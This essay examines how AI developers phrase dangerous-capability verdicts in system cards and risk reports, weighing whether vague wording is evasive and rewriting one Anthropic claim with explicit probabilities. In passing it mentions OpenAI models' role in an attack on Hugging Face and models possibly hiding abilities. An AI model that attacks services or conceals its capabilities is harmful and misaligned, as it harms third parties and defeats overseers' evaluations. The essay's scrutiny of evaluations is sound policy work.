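Stein-Perlman's 2025 critique went through the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic claim by claim and covered other companies in a footnote. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers, and Amazon did a little testing of its Nova models, but neither shared the results. Other companies had apparently run no such tests. The companies that published the most therefore got nearly all the criticism. A lawyer at a company that has published nothing might conclude that this is the safest choice, particularly now that California and Florida have used OpenAI's own statements in lawsuits against it.

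Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of how readers treat candour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic then changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", a change the commentary calls "quiet". Mowshowitz found some of the report's revelations alarming but came to think moderately better of Anthropic. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would tell everyone about them.

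His reaction makes sense, because a reader who already assumed that most developers have gaps of this kind learns little about Anthropic's safety from the admission, but a good deal about its honesty. That reader should think no better of a rival that has admitted nothing. Critics can help by asking rivals by name whether they have had the same fault.

The worry about penalizing disclosure is a reason to go easy on developers that disclose facts, but it does not extend to vague wording. A critic who asks for the figure behind "low" is objecting to something the developer did not disclose. Still, a document with half the figures is better than no document, and reviewers who score only published cards can make it look worse than publishing nothing.

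### Reasons to suspect evasion

Critics often say that a developer can easily state what would change its mind. Anthropic has since given an example in its August report, which used a test called CoBench to measure how many of the company's past technical problems a model can trace to their root cause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. Stating the threshold takes one sentence and reveals no method, and readers know which score to look for in the next report. OpenAI could have written a similar sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex.

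Committing to a threshold in writing is easy, but keeping to it can be hard, because it limits what the developer can release later and the limit may be a bad one. Anthropic's threshold of five times the unaided score may have been impossible to reach, and its majority rule for the Opus 4.5 survey was too lenient. Mowshowitz wants developers to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, but he accepts that if nobody can ever relax a rule, nobody will make it strict. He asks for a much higher bar for changes, especially when a release is pending.

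The real drawback of publishing a limit, then, is that the developer has less freedom on the day of release, which is what critics mean by accountability. A developer that thinks its draft limits are poor can publish them with a warning that they may change, and then has to explain each revision.

A second complaint is that developers are exact about how good their models are and vague about how dangerous they are. The contrast between "eight times as much code" and "not yet by a factor of 2" is an example. But system cards also contain many exact, unflattering scores, such as Opus 4's 83% on a virology task where 80% was the upper limit. Developers are usually vague when they draw conclusions from the scores, which is harder to do for weapons than for programming. Customers can try a coding model on their own work, whereas nobody can try out a biological attack, and Anthropic admitted that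 it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

The complaint is stronger where a developer had a countable result but described it only in vague words. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic described Opus 4's results on three simulated networks only as "generally higher performance" than an earlier model's. Difficulty of measurement can't explain that wording, since the possible scores were zero, one, two and three.

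Caveats that don't change the conclusion are another reason for suspicion. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objection in the August report but kept its conclusion. For example, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but acknowledged that it might be wrong and that many of its other claims would then fail. It still held that its arguments would probably support rating the risk from misaligned models "very low", though it settled on "low". Mowshowitz became somewhat less confident that the risk was low, because he had assumed that Anthropic would present its best arguments and had expected them to be better.

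Anthropic could answer that it did move the rating. But as Mowshowitz points out, no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so outsiders cannot tell how much doubt it takes to move the rating from one to the next.

Another argument is that developers have a growing incentive to be evasive. As models become more dangerous, a developer has to conceal more to keep calling the risk low, and it has more to lose from candour because governments will be readier to intervene. If so, the wording should have become more evasive between 2024 and 2026. The August claim fits that prediction. OpenAI's statement that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold and Anthropic's statement that it "had met" its own threshold do not, although both admissions had smaller consequences for the companies than readers might assume. OpenAI released Astra two days after its announcement, and Anthropic's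 policy did not require it to stop anything.

### Greenblatt's middle position

When Ryan Greenblatt criticised the evidence for Claude Opus 4.5, he blamed its shortcomings partly on Anthropic and partly on a difficult, unsolved problem. He thought Anthropic was mostly doing better than other companies. He suggested that a developer could openly say that evaluating abilities well is too hard, that it has more important things to worry about, and that it will therefore make its best guess and provide little or no assurance. On cybersecurity, he would have accepted a statement from Anthropic that it was no longer judging whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold, that it guessed they had not, and that it would not justify the guess.

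This would be more honest than "very low", because readers would know not to treat the verdict as a finding, and regulators would know they had to get assurance elsewhere. A developer that admitted its cards were rushed and its understanding poor could also use that to argue for a coordinated slowdown, which is hard to do while insisting that the cards are fine.

A guess that the developer admits is a guess can still be too vague to check. "Probably not" covers every chance below 50%, the same range that Anthropic's survey left open. Giving a percentage would take no extra work, and outsiders could then judge the developer's guesses by their track record, even if no single test was conclusive.

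Greenblatt's position also leaves open what a developer may do after such an admission. If a developer offers no assurance that a model is below a threshold, it has given no reason to omit the safeguards the threshold requires. The position is easiest to defend when the developer adds them anyway, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. A developer that guesses, says so and omits the safeguards has been honest, but other people bear the consequences if the guess is wrong. Greenblatt expected such situations to become more common. In late 2025 he called the current period "easy mode" and thought developers were already failing to some extent.

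### Whether the tests change decisions

Stein-Perlman raised a more basic doubt in 2025, writing that dangerous-capability tests might not really matter because he did not expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards, training or releases. He also saw little use for them in informing governments. If he is right, vague wording is a minor fault, since exact wording would have changed little.

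Anthropic's handling of Opus 4, a month earlier, was already evidence against him. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is stronger evidence, because halting work on its most advanced model was costly and OpenAI attributed the decision to internal evaluations. But the pause came 17 days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack on Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its development further while it overhauled its research and training systems, this time because of the attack. The attack seems to have influenced the company's decisions at least as much as its test results did.

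Other decisions fit his view better. Google corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on AI research by a factor of nearly five but kept the same conclusion. Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 and said it did not expect further testing to alter its decision. For Opus 4.6, the extra security and the sabotage report were in place regardless of the survey's results.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He now reads safety frameworks "seriously" but not "literally". He expects a developer to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to act as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have looked good so far, but he regrets the loss of the original idea, which was to agree in advance that the developer would do Y if X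 happened.

If Stein-Perlman is right, decisions depend on the judgement of the people in charge, and the documents describe that judgement afterwards. Outsiders then can't tell whether a verdict followed from the evidence or the developer had already reached it. They could tell, at least for the model being tested, if the developer had registered a rule before the test. So if his doubt is correct, exact claims are more valuable, because only they could reveal that the tests don't matter.

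### Evidence about motive

Vague wording can be evasive in effect even if no one intended it. To show that a developer chose it deliberately, critics would need different evidence, and three kinds are at least partly available.

The most direct evidence of evasion is a sharper private estimate. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report contained a central estimate that the public version left out. It is less clear whether Anthropic withheld it because the vaguer wording served the company better. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, named this as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. A company trying to hide the acceleration would be unlikely to have let him say this. Anthropic may have treated the estimate as commercially sensitive by default, without anyone considering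 how the omission would affect readers.

OpenAI's unpublished passing scores for GPT-5.3-Codex partly meet the test, because they are a more precise criterion but not a more precise estimate. The Opus 4.6 survey does not meet it, because nobody had asked staff for anything more precise than "under 50%". In 2024 OpenAI published its figures, though it called one effect "moderately large" in an appendix and used only "mild" in the summary. Nobody outside Google knows whether its case meets the test. Internal drafts and emails would be much better evidence of motive than anything now public. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

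Hedges that always lean one way would also be suspicious. Across the five cases, six of the ten main verdicts were reassuring: "mild", the verdicts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4, OpenAI's statement about autonomy, "very low" and "not yet by a factor of 2". Four were warnings: "on the cusp", the precaution for Opus 4, the treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and Anthropic's "have met". If each verdict were equally likely to go either way, six or more would be reassuring 38% of the time. Counting "on the cusp" as a reassurance, as Stein-Perlman did, raises the total to seven, and seven or more would be reassuring 17% of the time. Neither figure is evidence of a lean. The sample is also small and consists of disputed claims, and if most models were safe, most verdicts should be reassuring.

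The direction of the hedges within a single card is more informative. In February 2026 OpenAI resolved its doubt about cyber ability in favour of caution, and it had the necessary safeguards ready. It didn't do the same for autonomy, where caution would have required monitoring that it conceded was not yet adequate. A company that hedges according to convenience would produce this pattern, but so would different teams writing the two passages under time pressure, and the public record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

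The last test is whether a developer reinterprets its terms after the event. OpenAI comes closest to failing it. It called the wording on misalignment safeguards "ambiguous" only when it released a model that seemed to need them, and its new reading excused it. When Nolan asked whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical, OpenAI did not answer. But its later summary of the Critical definition dropped two phrases that had made the level harder to reach, which works against the company's interest.

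Anthropic has changed its terms more often and more openly. Three new versions of its policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic published a marked-up comparison with each. The last took effect one week before the date that the August report covers. In that report, Anthropic listed updated thresholds for automated research and new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz thinks the weapons threshold has become narrower, because it now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Frequent rewording just before an assessment makes it harder to compare one report with the next. But anyone can read the changes, and Anthropic has not since changed the wording to avoid a result. It declared the research threshold met on 10 November, and the July version of the policy was still in force on 2 December.

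None of the five cases proves motive. Anthropic's August wording is the clearest example of a developer that could have been more precise, and OpenAI's reinterpretation of its framework most clearly shows a developer benefiting from vagueness. The strongest sign that a company removed precision on purpose is xAI's deletion of capability thresholds from its draft framework, which is not one of the five cases. The 2024 trial shows hardly any evidence of a strategy.

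### One claim rewritten

Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 is a good claim to rewrite, because it was probably correct and still could not be checked. Anthropic wrote that the model was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research, and that the risk of a catastrophe was therefore very low. A version with just as much doubt in it might have read:

> We think there is a 10% chance that Opus 4.6, after three months' work on its tools, could do the job of an entry-level researcher. This is mostly a guess, and anything from 2% to 30% would be reasonable. If it could do the job, we would put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 200. We call the overall risk "very low", meaning below one in 500. METR holds a list of 20 past projects that each took a junior researcher about a week. If the model completes 12 or more of them without help by 31 May, we will withdraw this verdict.

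All the figures are invented, but they have to be consistent. A 10% chance of the ability and a one in 200 chance of catastrophe give a risk of one in 2,000. At 30%, the top of the range, the risk is about one in 670, which is still below the stated limit.

The trial would separate the possibilities fairly well. A model that could complete 80% of such projects would fall short of 12 about once in a hundred trials, and one that could complete only 40% would reach 12 about 6% of the time. If a model able to do the job would complete 80% of the projects and a model unable to do it 40%, a pass would raise the chance that Opus 4.6 has the ability from 10% to

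0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.06) = 65%

The risk of a catastrophe would rise to about one in 300, and "very low" would be false by Anthropic's own definition.

On the same assumptions, the stated 10% implies about a 15% chance of a pass, so a pass would carry 2.7 bits of surprise. For a reader who started from 2%, it would carry 3.7 bits, and for one who started from 30%, 1.6 bits. A failure would carry only about 0.2 bits, but it would lower the chance that the model has the ability from 10% to well below 1%, unless the engineers had built poor tools.

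Anthropic could have obtained better inputs without much trouble. METR recommended letting staff enter any percentage, which would have replaced the guessed 10% with 16 separate estimates. Greenblatt wanted harder tasks that take a person a week or two and that junior researchers can complete fairly reliably. Anthropic's past projects fit this description, and the company already knows how long they took people, though it would have to exclude any whose solutions the model had seen.

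The one in 200 is the weakest number, because Anthropic had no consensus on how likely the harm was. But a critic who thinks it should be one in 20 can now say so and work out that the risk would then be one in 200 even before the trial. Anthropic might object that 20 well-defined projects are easier than a real job, where a researcher has to cope with ambiguous instructions and weigh the organisation's priorities. It would have to raise that objection while choosing the projects, before seeing the trial score.
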